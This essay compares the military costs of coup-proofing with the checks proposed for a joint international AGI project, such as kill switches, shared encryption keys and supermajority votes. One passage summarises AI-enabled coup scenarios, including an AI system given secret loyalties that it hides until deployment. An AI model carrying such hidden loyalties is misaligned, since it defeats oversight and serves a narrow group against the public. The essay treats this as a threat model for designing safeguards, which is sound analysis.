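# What the Military Cost of Coup-Proofing Suggests About Checks on a Joint AGI Project

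## Coup-proofing and the checks proposed for a joint AGI project

Coup-proofing is the political science term for measures a ruler takes to make it harder for his own armed forces to seize power. He may set up a second army to watch the first, promote officers from his home town, move commanders on before their troops grow attached to them, or keep units from training together. Scholars have long argued that armies treated this way fight worse. Several writers on artificial intelligence now want governments to build the most powerful AI systems together in one project, and they propose checks to stop any single country or small group from using it to take power. These checks include votes that need large majorities, computing sites in several countries, and keys that work only when several members agree. If coup-proofing makes rulers lose battles, the checks on a joint AI project might slow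 it down or make its work worse. The effect would depend on what each check does to the people and machines under it, and some coup-proofing measures have much closer counterparts in the AI proposals than others.

### How rulers guard against their own armies

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, usually soldiers. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, drew on fourteen earlier studies to define the term. The perpetrators must come from the military or another part of the state elite, they must act illegally and openly, and their target must be the sitting chief executive. The coup need not be violent. It counts as a success if the plotters hold power for seven days, so the men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne exclude foreign invasions and self-coups, in which a leader already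 in office seizes powers that the constitution denies him. They removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidates. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of armies, but they matter when applying the research to a joint AGI project, because the people who propose one fear heads of government and partner states as well as disloyal insiders.

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), the classic account of how rulers protect themselves from coups, seeks to explain how Hafez al-Asad in Syria, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family had lasted so long. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then Asad took over, and he was still president when the paper appeared.

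A ruler can deal with a dangerous army by buying its goodwill or by reducing its ability to organise a coup. Buying goodwill tends to backfire, because more money and equipment also make the army more capable of a coup. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, therefore uses "coup-proofing" only for measures that reduce this ability, which is the sense relevant to AI.

The best-known tool is counterbalancing, which means setting up rival armed forces that can resist one another. In Saudi Arabia as Quinlivan described it, the regular army was based in military cities near the borders, and the National Guard, which recruited from tribes loyal to the royal family, had garrisons between the army and the capital. Such a parallel force has to be able to fight any disloyal units that reach the few places that matter in a coup, so it need not match the army in size or be able to win a civil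 war.

Loyalty selection means choosing or promoting people for political reliability or group membership rather than skill. Saddam Hussein used party dossiers, which recorded the tribal ties of every member of the ruling Baath Party, to put trusted men in key posts and sideline those whose loyalty he doubted.

Rulers also rotate commanders so that no officer builds a following among his troops. Muammar Gaddafi did this frequently in Libya. They restrict communication and joint training too, as Saddam did among his commanders. The Saudi air force commonly limited the fuel for training flights, which kept its pilots within a short range.

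Quinlivan also includes overlapping security agencies that watch the army and one another. In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the Iraqi regime's only security chief, nearly overthrew it despite poor organisation and little political support. The government responded by creating more agencies and repeatedly reshuffling them.

All of these tools make it hard for a few officers to act together, quickly and in secret. The more units the plotters must win over or defeat, the more conversations they need, and any of them may reach an informer.

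### The trade-off

But armies also win battles by acting together quickly. A force strong enough to protect a ruler can remove him, and if he weakens it for his own safety, he also weakens it against his enemies. Sudduth describes several ways this happens. Officers who owe their rank to loyalty have little reason to learn to lead. Commanders who move every few months do not get to know their troops. Units that have never trained together cannot coordinate under fire, and money spent on a palace guard is not available to the regular army. Her usual examples are Iraq, which showed little ability to run complex operations in its war with Iran and again in the Gulf War, and Libya, which fought poorly in Chad.

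Coup-proofing harms what political scientists call military effectiveness, which is how well a force turns its people and equipment into results in battle. A common measure is the loss-exchange ratio, one side's dead in a battle or war divided by the other side's dead. Statistical studies find that states that coup-proof more than their opponents do worse on this measure.

At least one way of preventing coups also makes an army better at its job. Quinlivan found that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria all built proper military academies and staff colleges, and he thought this helped protect their rulers. A technically skilled officer sees how much force he would need to beat the parallel army, so he wants detailed plans and more units. That requires more accomplices and raises the chance of discovery. A designer of checks for an AI project would do well to look for measures that also make the project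 better at its work.

Not all rulers sacrifice military effectiveness to prevent coups, and how much they give up depends on how much they fear one. In 1996, Stephen Biddle and Robert Zirkle compared Iraq with North Vietnam. According to Sudduth, they found that Saddam purged and reshuffled his officers because he had good reason to expect a coup, while the leaders in Hanoi, who had little to fear, relaxed their political controls.

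Researchers have not settled how well coup-proofing prevents coups. According to case studies, it made the rulers of Iraq, Egypt, Syria and Yemen safer over time. The statistical studies that Sudduth reviews have mixed results. One found fewer coup attempts, and fewer successful ones, where paramilitary forces were large relative to the regular army, but no effect from the number of separate military organisations. Another found that counterbalancing goes with fewer attempts up to a point and with more attempts beyond it. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated measures lengthen a ruler's time in office, but that his risk of falling to a coup remains high while he is there. A check that slows an organisation down is justified only if it helps stop a seizure of power, and even for armies, with six decades of cases,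 researchers still disagree about how often it does.

### What a joint AGI project is, and what its proposers fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the AI research organisation Forethought, adds that the system must do this work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which its author acknowledges is a stricter definition than some others use. A joint AGI project is a single project to build AGI that several governments fund and oversee together. No such project exists. The alternatives usually debated are a project run by the United States alone, regulated private companies, and a global project under the United Nations.

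Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the fear that shapes these proposals. If engineers can make an AI system pursue the goals its builders choose, the project's governing board would by default have the final say over those goals. If AGI also speeds up AI research so sharply that systems far beyond human ability soon follow, known as an intelligence explosion, the project might gain so large an advantage that no outsider could stop it. It could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and keep rivals from building anything comparable. The project would then be a de facto world government, and the people in charge of it would decide whether to hand any power back.

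The authors call this speculative. They think it is more likely with a faster, longer explosion and a project that needs less from outsiders. But they argue that if it is possible at all, several governments should share control, so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers seizures of power within a single country, including established democracies. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Advanced AI could remove that need in several ways. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company might build secret loyalties into a system that passes every test and acts on them only after the military has deployed it. A handful of officials might keep the best tools for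 hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

The military comparison first weakens here, because coup-proofing works against plotters who need accomplices. It makes accomplices hard to find, hard to communicate with and likely to report the plot. A plotter with a workforce of loyal AI systems has much less need for human accomplices. This helps explain why the designers of AI projects rely so heavily on hardware and software controls, rather than on rivalry and surveillance among staff alone.

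### Two designs for a joint project

In an early design, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one highly secure facility for developing advanced AI and a moratorium on such work everywhere else in the world. Member states would have cloud-computing firms block any training run (the computation by which a model learns) above a set size; the paper suggested 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Scientists at the facility would work in compartments, under strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and would risk prison if they disclosed secrets. Recruiters would weigh expertise, conflicts of interest and security, and try to hire from many countries.

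MAGIC's security rules address leaks, theft and misuse more than a takeover by a member state. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether governments would ever agree to the scheme, but they acknowledged that centralising research and suppressing it elsewhere could be inefficient and limit innovation. They also raised the possibility of a looser arrangement of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be harder to secure.

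Forethought's January 2026 note is much more specific about who might betray whom. Its proposed scheme, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the body that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Nine founding members would set up the project and hold special rights in its decisions. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan does too, but the author leaves it out to improve the chance that China will join later as an ordinary member.

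Members would agree to stop training frontier models, the most advanced ones, outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MAGIC threshold, and a member could exceed it only with the project's approval and oversight. A government that exceeded the limit without approval and hid the work from its partners would be running a covert national programme.

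Votes would be allocated by investment, and the United States would hold 52 percent so that it could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need a supermajority of two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

The proposal adds physical checks to the votes. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches that could shut down the project's computers. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever holds them can run it. Each founder would hold part of the key, and it would take two thirds of the founders acting together to decrypt the weights. The proposal includes this shared key only if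 engineers can make it work. Forethought proposes both the switches and the key in case the United States tries to take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

The author thinks most of the benefit of a joint project comes from combining at least a brief monopoly on AGI with limits on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. These aims conflict, much as an army's strength conflicts with a ruler's safety. The monopoly would let members slow down at dangerous moments, but it would also make the project worth seizing.

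The author describes the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, does not currently plan to take the research further, and expects to be wrong about many specifics. The note compares an international project with an American one. Bureaucracy could cause the international project to fall behind competitors or to make incompetent decisions that end with AI systems taking over, and having more participants could make secrets harder to keep. But the project might also have a larger lead (the time by which the front project is ahead of its nearest rival), because its members would pool their resources. The author would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, partly so that the project could go slowly at crucial points. The note therefore leaves open whether a joint project would be faster or slower than an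 American one.

### What it means to coup-proof a centralised project

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the military term themselves. They would prefer governments not to centralise AI development unless other risks require it, because a single project would make several of their coup scenarios easier to carry out. Nobody outside the project would understand the technology well enough to audit the leader's systems for secret loyalties. A project without competitors would also have less reason to share its best capabilities. And if the government and the army bought all their AI from one supplier, a single hidden flaw would affect every system they used. Iraq had a similar problem with Kzar, whose powerful agency had no equal to watch it.

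They also count the benefits of centralising: less racing, more money for safety, better protection against theft. If governments go ahead, a "coup-proof" plan in their sense has four parts:

- as little centralisation as possible, for instance a partnership with companies in preference to nationalisation, and several organisations selling access to the project's systems;
- oversight by several public bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied nations;
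- formal rules for the use of AI, such as a ban on serving one person's or party's political gain;
- a structure in which senior officials check one another, so that nobody can decide too much alone.

They want any centralised project to follow their wider advice to AI developers, which extends to daily work. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review all code. Access to models without safeguards could require permission from more than one person. Staff should also take a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and store it in several places, so that they can detect later tampering.

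They concede that many of these security measures "could reduce productivity or create legal risk", but they don't estimate by how much. In their account, the burden also matters because a leader who wants to remove a burdensome safeguard can say he is doing it for efficiency, an excuse he lacks when the burden is small. The fingerprint seems to impose little burden, since researchers have little more to do once someone has taken it, whereas a rule that several people must read every line of code uses up working hours for as long as it lasts.

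### The counterparts, side by side

The table pairs each military tool with its closest counterpart in the AI proposals. The pairing is an analogy. No joint AGI project exists to test it on, and evidence about armies can suggest where a check might hurt such a project but not how much.

| Coup-proofing tool | Example from an army | Nearest proposed counterpart | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival forces | Saudi National Guard stationed between the army and the capital | Computing sites split among founding members; several organisations selling access | Forethought (2026); Forethought (2025) |
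| Loyalty selection | Saddam's use of tribal records to fill key posts | Background checks, monitoring of staff, recruitment that represents many countries | Hausenloy and colleagues |
| Rotation of commanders | Gaddafi's frequent reshuffling of officers | None; the closest is giving each stage of development to a different team | Forethought (2025) |
| Restricted communication and joint training | Saddam's limits on contact among commanders | Scientists working in separate compartments | Hausenloy and colleagues |
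| Physical limits on what a force can do | Restricted fuel for Saudi training flights | Kill switches and shared keys, with supermajority votes behind them | Forethought (2026) |
| Overlapping security agencies | Iraq's agencies after 1973 | Independent audits; oversight by legislatures, courts and allies | Forethought (2025) |

Some rows in the table match more closely than others. Compartments in a laboratory work in nearly the same way as limits on contact between commanders, and would probably do similar harm to work that depends on people talking. Vetting is less like filling a command with one's relatives, because a background check screens out spies but otherwise leaves skill as the main ground for hiring. Reserving posts by nationality would be closer. Coup-proofing also involves rotating commanders, but nobody proposes to rotate the heads of an AGI project.

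Coup-proofing is also imposed by a ruler on subordinates who have no say in it, whereas the founders of a joint project would be placing checks on one another. The strongest founder, the United States, would have half the computers on its soil and a majority of the votes, and it would have to consent to switches and keys that exist mainly to restrain it. If the American government broke the agreement, it would be more like a president overthrowing the constitution than a colonel seizing the palace, and Powell and Thyne removed such presidential takeovers from their data.

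## How much coup-proofing costs in war

To estimate how much coup-proofing weakens an army in war, a researcher has to measure how well the army fought and how much its ruler had interfered with it. The interference is harder to measure. Political scientists have used several proxies for it, including the number of rival forces a state keeps and whether it has had a recent coup. The results are hard to combine mainly because these proxies measure different things.

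### Losses for each enemy lost

Victory is hard to use as a measure of military effectiveness because many battles give both sides something. Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 ended with Israeli troops encircling the Egyptian Third Army, but it raised President Sadat's standing in the Arab world. Biddle and Long (2004) give this example in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* to explain why they prefer the loss-exchange ratio, which divides the attacker's casualties by the defender's. If the attacker loses 3,000 soldiers and the defender 2,000, the ratio is 1.5, and a higher ratio means the attacker did worse. The ratio can be calculated without deciding who won, distinguishes a rout from a narrow defeat, and works for anything from a battalion to an army group. However, it doesn't measure territorial or political gains, and an army with a bad ratio can still win if it has enough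 soldiers.

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, tested the trade-off by comparing battlefield outcomes in pairs of attackers and defenders. They expected the side with more coup-proofing to fight worse. The more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each defending soldier killed. Sudduth, who reports this result, gives its direction but not its size.

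Their measure of coup-proofing is the effective number of military organisations in a country. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, explain how it works. A researcher lists every organisation in the country that could fight on the ground, whether army or paramilitary, and counts its regulars and active reserves. He then works out each organisation's share of the total, squares the shares, adds them up and divides one by the sum:

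effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Political scientists first used the formula to count parties. A country with an army of 100,000 and two other forces of 50,000 each has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The squares of these shares add up to 0.375, so the effective number of forces is 1/0.375, or about 2.67. Three equal forces would score 3, and a single army would score 1.

Squaring gives large forces most of the weight. A state with an army of 190,000 and a palace guard of 10,000 scores only 1.1, hardly more than a state with no guard. Yet Quinlivan's account of parallel forces implies that a small guard can be enough to stop a coup. The score can also be higher for reasons unrelated to coups. Böhmelt and colleagues acknowledge that some states simply have more specialised security forces.

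The formula doesn't include promotion, rotation or training, so Pilster and Böhmelt's result is strictly about dividing an army. But rulers tend to use several coup-proofing methods at once, and a high effective number may partly reflect unmeasured purges and favouritism.

### Counting coups before a war

Biddle and Long's study is older and broader. They began with 381 battles fought since 1900, from the Russo-Japanese War to the Arab-Israeli war of 1982, in a database that a private research organisation had compiled for the US Army. They could use only 223 of these because of gaps in the records. For each battle, they noted whether the attacker or the defender had had more coups in the five years before the war. They treated coups as a sign of the worst civil-military relations, under which leaders often resort to coup-proofing.

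Where the attacker had the worse record of coups, it lost more soldiers for each soldier the defender lost, even after controlling for troop numbers, weapons, democracy, education and religion. The coefficient was 0.40, and a result that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Where the defender had the worse record, the attacker lost fewer, as expected, but the coefficient of 0.15 was too small to distinguish from chance.

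These coefficients are for the logarithm of the ratio, but the published table labels the outcome only "log(LER)" and doesn't give the base. Any percentage quoted from this study therefore depends on a guess about the base. If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is in this kind of work, 0.40 means that the attacker lost about one and a half times as many soldiers for each defender lost as it otherwise would have. If the base is ten, it lost about two and a half times as many.

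The battle records are also poor. In 1984 army historians checked 159 entries from eight battles in the first version of the database and judged 67 percent of them wrong. The Army revised it twice. Biddle and Long then removed duplicate battles and checked another 33 entries, of which six were off by a fifth or more. They argue that errors unrelated to coups would make a real effect harder to detect but would not create a false one. That is fair, but the argument does not cover how the battles were chosen, and the compilers' reasons for including some and leaving out others are obscure.

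The sample contains 223 battles, but the comparison rests on a much smaller number of pairs of states. The coup record is fixed before a war starts, so it has the same value for every battle between the same two states in that war.

The most damaging criticism of the coup count comes from Narang and Talmadge (2018). In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, they point out that neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, so this method treats them as equals. American officers accepted civilian rule, while Saddam Hussein had purged any Iraqi officers who might attempt a coup. The method therefore makes a state that coup-proofs successfully look like a healthy democracy, which would tend to hide the cost of coup-proofing. But it can also exaggerate that cost, because coups themselves do damage when the winners remove the losers from command, as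 they usually do. Biddle and Long may have counted some of this damage as an effect of coup-proofing.

### Thirteen questions about each army

Narang and Talmadge built a new dataset to get around this problem. According to *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, they asked thirteen questions about every state that had fought an interstate war over the past century. The questions included whether the country had ever had a military coup, whether an intelligence agency existed to watch the regular army, whether the army had put down dissent at home in the last five years, and whether civilian leaders and officers had a regular forum for exchanging information. Narang and Talmadge then compared the answers with who won.

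States that engaged in coup-proofing were substantially less likely to win wars, as were states whose armies had a large role at home. Narang and Talmadge report that this remained true when they accounted for regime type and material capabilities.

The summary also gives results for each practice. Armies that excluded officers on grounds other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to be defeated as armies that did not. Armies deeply involved in running the country lost at nearly three times the rate of the rest. Paramilitary forces, heavily armed police and ideological training had no significant effect on who won.

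If the breakdown is right, the method of coup-proofing matters more than the amount. A ruler could keep a second army without much hurting his chances in war, while picking officers by tribe might ruin them. It would be useful to know whether checks on an AI project also differ in how much harm they do, since some proposals divide the work among sites and others might reserve posts by nationality.

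The breakdown, however, deserves less confidence than the overall finding. In their abstract, Narang and Talmadge describe only the overall effect of coup-proofing, and Chicago Policy Review gives no margin of error for the threefold figure. It also quotes them as writing that each of the discriminating armies "lost wars, and lost them in fewer than six months". That cannot apply to every army that chose officers for loyalty, because Iraq fought Iran for eight years. Either the researchers used a narrow definition, which would leave few cases, or the summary condensed a more careful statement.

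Paramilitary forces may still hurt a state's performance in war, even though their estimated effect is not statistically significant. Interstate wars are so rare that a moderate effect can easily go undetected. To show that one coup-proofing tool does more military damage than another, a researcher would have to test the difference between their effects directly, not just find that only one of them is significant.

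Pilster and Böhmelt, by contrast, found that divided armies lose more men per enemy killed. Both findings could be true, because a country with rival forces might lose more soldiers and still win the war through numbers or stubbornness. Narang and Talmadge also covered a longer period, and they looked at whether a paramilitary force exists, while Pilster and Böhmelt looked at how evenly a state has split its troops.

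Where the ruler keeps his second force probably matters too. Powell (2017), who studied civil wars, argued that reliance on coup-proofing units does most harm when a leader will not send them away from the capital. He therefore expected the harm to depend on how much the leader feared a coup. A ruler who feels secure can use his guard as an ordinary part of the army, while one who fears a coup keeps it near the palace and sends the remaining troops to the front. *Capital gains* (2026), a recent study of battlefield performance, treats distance from the capital as a handicap for government troops and argues that the handicap changes with the degree of counterbalancing. If that is correct, a single average for paramilitary forces combines battles near the capital with battles at the border and may not describe either well.

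Another response to the disagreement among measures is to combine them. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, treats coup-proofing as a quantity that nobody can observe directly and estimates it using item response theory, the statistical method examiners use to infer a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Jin's indicators include security forces outside the military chain of command, civilians in cabinet posts such as defence and the interior, purges, and cuts to military spending. The model estimates from the data how much each indicator should count and produces a score for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005.

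Such a score would distinguish Saddam's Iraq from the United States far better than a count of coups. Its drawback for the comparison with AI is that it combines measures that may harm military performance to very different degrees. Appointing a civilian defence minister and purging the general staff both raise a country's score, but only the purge removes experienced commanders.

### Wealth as a rival explanation

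Rich countries have both fewer coups and better tanks than poor ones. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, argued that earlier researchers had mistaken the effects of wealth for those of politics and culture. A country with a productive economy can make reliable equipment and afford to let soldiers practise with it. He notes that the engines of Soviet T-62 tanks reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its weapons in storage and brought them out for exercises once or twice a year.

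The example shows how hard it is to tell whether poverty or politics explains a military's losses. A Soviet tank crew with its vehicle in storage and a Saudi pilot with rationed fuel both get too little practice, the crew because of poverty and the pilot because of politics. Battle records show the losses but not why practice was lacking.

Beckley added one variable to Biddle and Long's data on 223 battles: the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per head. A positive number in the table means the attacker lost more soldiers for each defender lost.

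| | Without income | With income added |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker had more coups | 0.40* | 0.48** |
| Defender had more coups | −0.15 | −0.32** |
| Attacker's share of education | −1.13* | −0.26 |
| Attacker's share of democracy | 0.36** | 0.72** |
| Attacker's share of income per head | not included | −1.89** |

*One star marks significance at the 5 percent level, two stars at the 1 percent level.*

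Income had a strong effect. The apparent benefit of education shrank until it was no longer significant, and so did the two religious differences that Biddle and Long had found significant. But both coup coefficients grew and passed the stricter test. Beckley's results are therefore weaker evidence against the military cost of bad civil-military relations than his general argument suggests. His estimate of 0.48, in natural logarithms, means that attackers with the worse coup record lost about 1.6 times as many soldiers per defender, with a 95 percent range from roughly 1.2 to 2.2.

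He doesn't read the result as evidence on coup-proofing. In his view, coups show political instability, and the lack of a coup often means that a leader has already crippled his army. His example is the Arab states, which he says rarely have coups despite very hostile relations between rulers and officers. Narang and Talmadge make the same objection, and it is correct in general, but it has less force for these battles. The Arab armies in the database fought between 1948 and 1982, and by Quinlivan's count, coup attempts in Arab states were frequent for most of that time.

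Beckley also tried another measure of stability, based on how firmly democratic or autocratic each government was. More settled governments had better loss ratios, but the advantage disappeared once he controlled for income. So general political stability does not seem to explain the coup result. Something more specific to relations between rulers and soldiers could explain it, though his second measure might equally have been too crude.

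His finding on wealth also depends on how he measured it. When he replaced income with energy use or steel production per head and kept the religious variables in, wealth was no longer significant and two of the religious variables became significant again. Henderson and Bayer (2018) studied whole wars in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* and found that wealth, democracy and military capability each raised the chance of victory, so wealth did not account for the effects of the other two. They also found that states with greater capabilities won more often whether they were richer or more democratic.

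Coup-proofing may be part of how wealth affects military performance, rather than a competing explanation. Beckley suggests that rich states protect their rulers from internal threats and let them concentrate on foreign enemies, so good relations with the army are one way wealth produces better soldiers. If so, poverty makes rulers fear coups, and they respond with coup-proofing that leads to defeat.

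The best answer to the wealth argument may be Biddle and Zirkle's comparison of Iraq with North Vietnam. Iraq had oil money and North Vietnam was very poor, yet the Iraqi army was the one that struggled. Beckley mentions North Vietnam as one of a few exceptions to the wealth argument. The exception is awkward because North Vietnam had looser political controls over its army, and the coup-proofing argument predicts that such an army would fight well.

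### Which rulers coup-proof, and which wars they fight

Controlling for income does not account for every kind of weakness. A government with few loyal officials and a divided population may fear a coup and also have a bad army, which might have been just as bad without coup-proofing. This is a serious problem because most scholars hold that rulers adopt coup-proofing when they feel threatened.

Jin notes, however, that some researchers have found that leaders take such steps when the risk of a coup is low, perhaps because a purge is safest when the officers are too weak to resist. If they are right, rulers who coup-proof are often secure, and the statistical studies are more likely to understate the damage coup-proofing does in war than to exaggerate it.

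According to Böhmelt and colleagues, Pilster and Böhmelt showed that states in a threatening neighbourhood invest less in coup-proofing. Such states presumably also train harder and buy better weapons, which would explain part of their success against heavily coup-proofed opponents. Still, their behaviour is evidence that coup-proofing weakens armies in battle. Rulers who relax their controls as a foreign enemy gets stronger must believe that the controls make their armies fight worse, and they know those armies better than researchers working from a database do.

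Beckley points out that when one side is clearly superior, the other usually gives way without fighting, so most wars are between states that are fairly evenly matched in strength and determination. The materially weaker side has won about half of the wars of the modern era. A coup-proofed state that goes to war probably has something to make up for its weakened army, such as numbers or a strong ally. Wins and losses would therefore understate how much coup-proofing weakens an army.

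Another bias runs in the opposite direction. Sudduth describes recent work suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes have little to fear at home from a defeat, because their officers cannot easily punish them with a coup. They can therefore risk wars that a more vulnerable leader would avoid. If they do, coup-proofed states will lose more often for reasons unrelated to how their soldiers fight. No one has worked out which of these biases is larger.

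A better test would follow the same two states over time and see whether their loss ratio shifted when one of them changed its coup-proofing. This would control for every lasting difference between them, including culture, geography and most of the difference in wealth. Beckley took a step toward this by giving each pair of states its own term in the model. That brought the number of variables to 64, and with only a few hundred battles, none of the results was significant.

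Case studies can follow one army through a change of policy. They have convinced many scholars that coup-proofing does real harm, partly because they show how the harm happens. But they can't show the average effect, and researchers tend to choose dramatic cases.

### Why no percentage carries over to AI

Only the estimate for coups has a usable margin of error here. It puts the loss ratio at between 1.2 and 2.2 times as bad, and it depends on an assumption about logarithms. The evidence consistently links coup-proofing itself to worse losses and fewer victories, and there is a second-hand report that one form of it tripled the rate of defeat. Severe coup-proofing, with purges and appointments by loyalty, is very probably a serious handicap. The statistical evidence can't rule out that milder or narrower versions do little harm.

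None of these figures measures productivity. If an army loses 60 percent more men per enemy killed, that does not mean it works 60 percent more slowly, and an AGI project has no equivalent ratio. The project would produce models, research results and months of lead over rivals, and it would not produce them in combat.

The measures of coup-proofing also transfer poorly to a joint AGI project. Forethought's plan would put half of the project's computing in the United States. If the other eight founding members shared the rest equally, the formula for armies would give an effective number of about 3.6, which is higher than for the divided army in the worked example. But the formula counts organisations that could fight one another, and the computing sites would all work for a single project. The formula also doesn't measure whether engineers at different sites can talk to each other.

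The countries also differ. Most of the evidence on severe coup-proofing comes from states where officers had seized power before and might do so again. Beckley cites research finding that no democracy with an income above $6,055 a head had ever fallen. All nine proposed founders are rich democracies, and their governments would be unlikely to treat the project's scientists as Saddam treated his generals.

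Pilster and Böhmelt also compared opposing sides, and found that an army did worse when it was more coup-proofed than its opponent. An American or Chinese national project would have its own background checks, compartments and security officers, so a joint project's checks would put it at a disadvantage only to the extent that they went beyond those. The joint project might also have more money and chips than any rival. A loss-exchange ratio leaves out that kind of advantage because it measures how well each soldier fights, not how many reinforcements are coming.

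## Choosing staff for loyalty or nationality

Armies that exclude officers on grounds other than merit seem to lose wars more often. A joint AGI project would also have reasons to look beyond merit when it hires, because member governments would want their own citizens inside it and would want to keep spies out. Whether hiring rules that serve these aims would do comparable harm depends on why choosing officers for loyalty harms an army. A ruler who chooses this way has fewer people to pick from. Worse, he may also come to avoid able people because they are able.

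### Why a leader might want a weaker general

The trade-off between strength and safety applies to individual generals as well as whole armies. *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies* (Bausch 2018) presents two formal models of this trade-off, one about loyalty and one about rotation.

In the loyalty model, a leader appoints a general to fight a war. Some candidates are more likely to win, and some belong to the leader's own subgroup, which makes them more loyal. The whole group shares the benefits of victory equally and receives something even if it loses. The general may attempt a coup, which succeeds half the time, about the rate Powell and Thyne found for real coups. If the coup fails, he loses a bonus. If it succeeds, he keeps the bonus and becomes leader, while the old leader suffers a penalty but keeps her share of the winnings. The leader always appoints the best general if he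 comes from her own subgroup, but if he is an outsider and coups are possible, she may prefer a weaker one she trusts.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the leader might sacrifice to stay in office. Suppose victory is worth 50 points to each member of the group, and staying in office is worth another 40 to her. If she appoints an able outsider, who will attempt a coup, she loses half of the 40 points on average. She would therefore accept a loyal insider, who will not attempt one, even if his chance of winning was up to 40 percentage points lower, since 40 percent of 50 is also 20. Everyone else in the group would also lose up to 20 points from the lower chance of victory, but would gain nothing from her staying in office.

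In the rotation model, generals gain skill from fighting, even when they lose. Past a certain level of experience, a general becomes strong enough to attempt a coup. The leader therefore replaces him before he reaches that level, and the army loses his experience.

Bausch then had people play these games in a laboratory. He compared groups in which generals could attempt coups with groups whose leader never changed and groups that elected their leader. Leaders who faced coups were more likely to choose loyal generals and to rotate them. Even when the best general was from their own subgroup, they appointed him only 92.4 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent in the other groups. An insider who had once attempted a coup was less likely to get the command again, so leaders seem to have learned to distrust particular insiders as well as outsiders.

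Elected leaders passed over the best available general only 21 times, and one participant made six of those choices, so a single person could noticeably affect the results. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the threat of a coup is enough to make people accept weaker generals, even without a history of tribal conflict or dictatorship. Each round included a war, which gave these leaders more reason to want a good general than most rulers have. The experiment can't show how much worse loyal generals perform in real wars, because the rules of the game fixed each general's chance of winning.

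Generals also adapt to how rulers treat them. In the model in *Rulers and Generals*, a general has private information about whether local conditions favour attack or defence. The ruler sees only the battle's outcome and can't easily tell bad luck from incompetence. The general is more willing to act on what he knows if the ruler can credibly promise to treat him humanely after removing him. If he could be imprisoned for a bold decision that fails, he has good reason to be cautious.

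A scientist who loses her job at an AI laboratory can normally find another. A joint project might change that, because both main designs would ban frontier training elsewhere. Dismissed researchers would then have to leave the field, so researchers might become as cautious about risky ideas as generals are about risky attacks.

### Iraq under Nouri al-Maliki

Bausch's real-world case is the Iraqi army under Nouri al-Maliki, who was prime minister from 2006 to 2014. Maliki had reason to fear a coup, because Iraq had been through six coups and countercoups since independence in 1932, and seven more attempts had failed (Gaub 2016, *An Unhappy Marriage*). He promoted officers without parliament's approval by calling the appointments temporary. He brought in men with little or no military expertise, known as integration officers, to inform on their colleagues. He purged Kurdish officers from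 the two divisions in Mosul and replaced them with loyalists. Officers close to him faced no consequences when they failed.

According to Gaub, these measures succeeded in leaving the army unable to stage a coup. But when the Islamic State attacked Mosul in June 2014, four well-armed divisions fell apart. *Inside the Collapse of the Iraqi Army's 2nd Division* (Abbas and Trombly 2014) draws on interviews in which many soldiers said their positions had collapsed without a shot. Abbas and Trombly argue that coup-proofing leaves good commanders unrewarded, because an officer who shows initiative and wins becomes a potential threat. Most Iraqi officers kept quiet, but the commander of the Seventeenth Division resigned in 2013 and complained publicly about unprofessional orders.

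The government also replaced commanders too often. In the two years before Mosul fell, it changed the area's top military officials at least seven times, and according to the Washington Institute's *Reshuffling Iraqi Generals*, each change was for the worse. A former American commander in northern Iraq recalled that when he left in 2008, people who didn't know Mosul were already replacing the Sunni officers there.

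Maliki's successor, Haider al-Abadi, restored several American-trained commanders soon after he took office in 2014, and Iraqi forces retook two dozen cities in three years. The Washington Institute credits the change of commanders, but an American-led coalition was helping the Iraqis by then and must deserve a good part of the credit.

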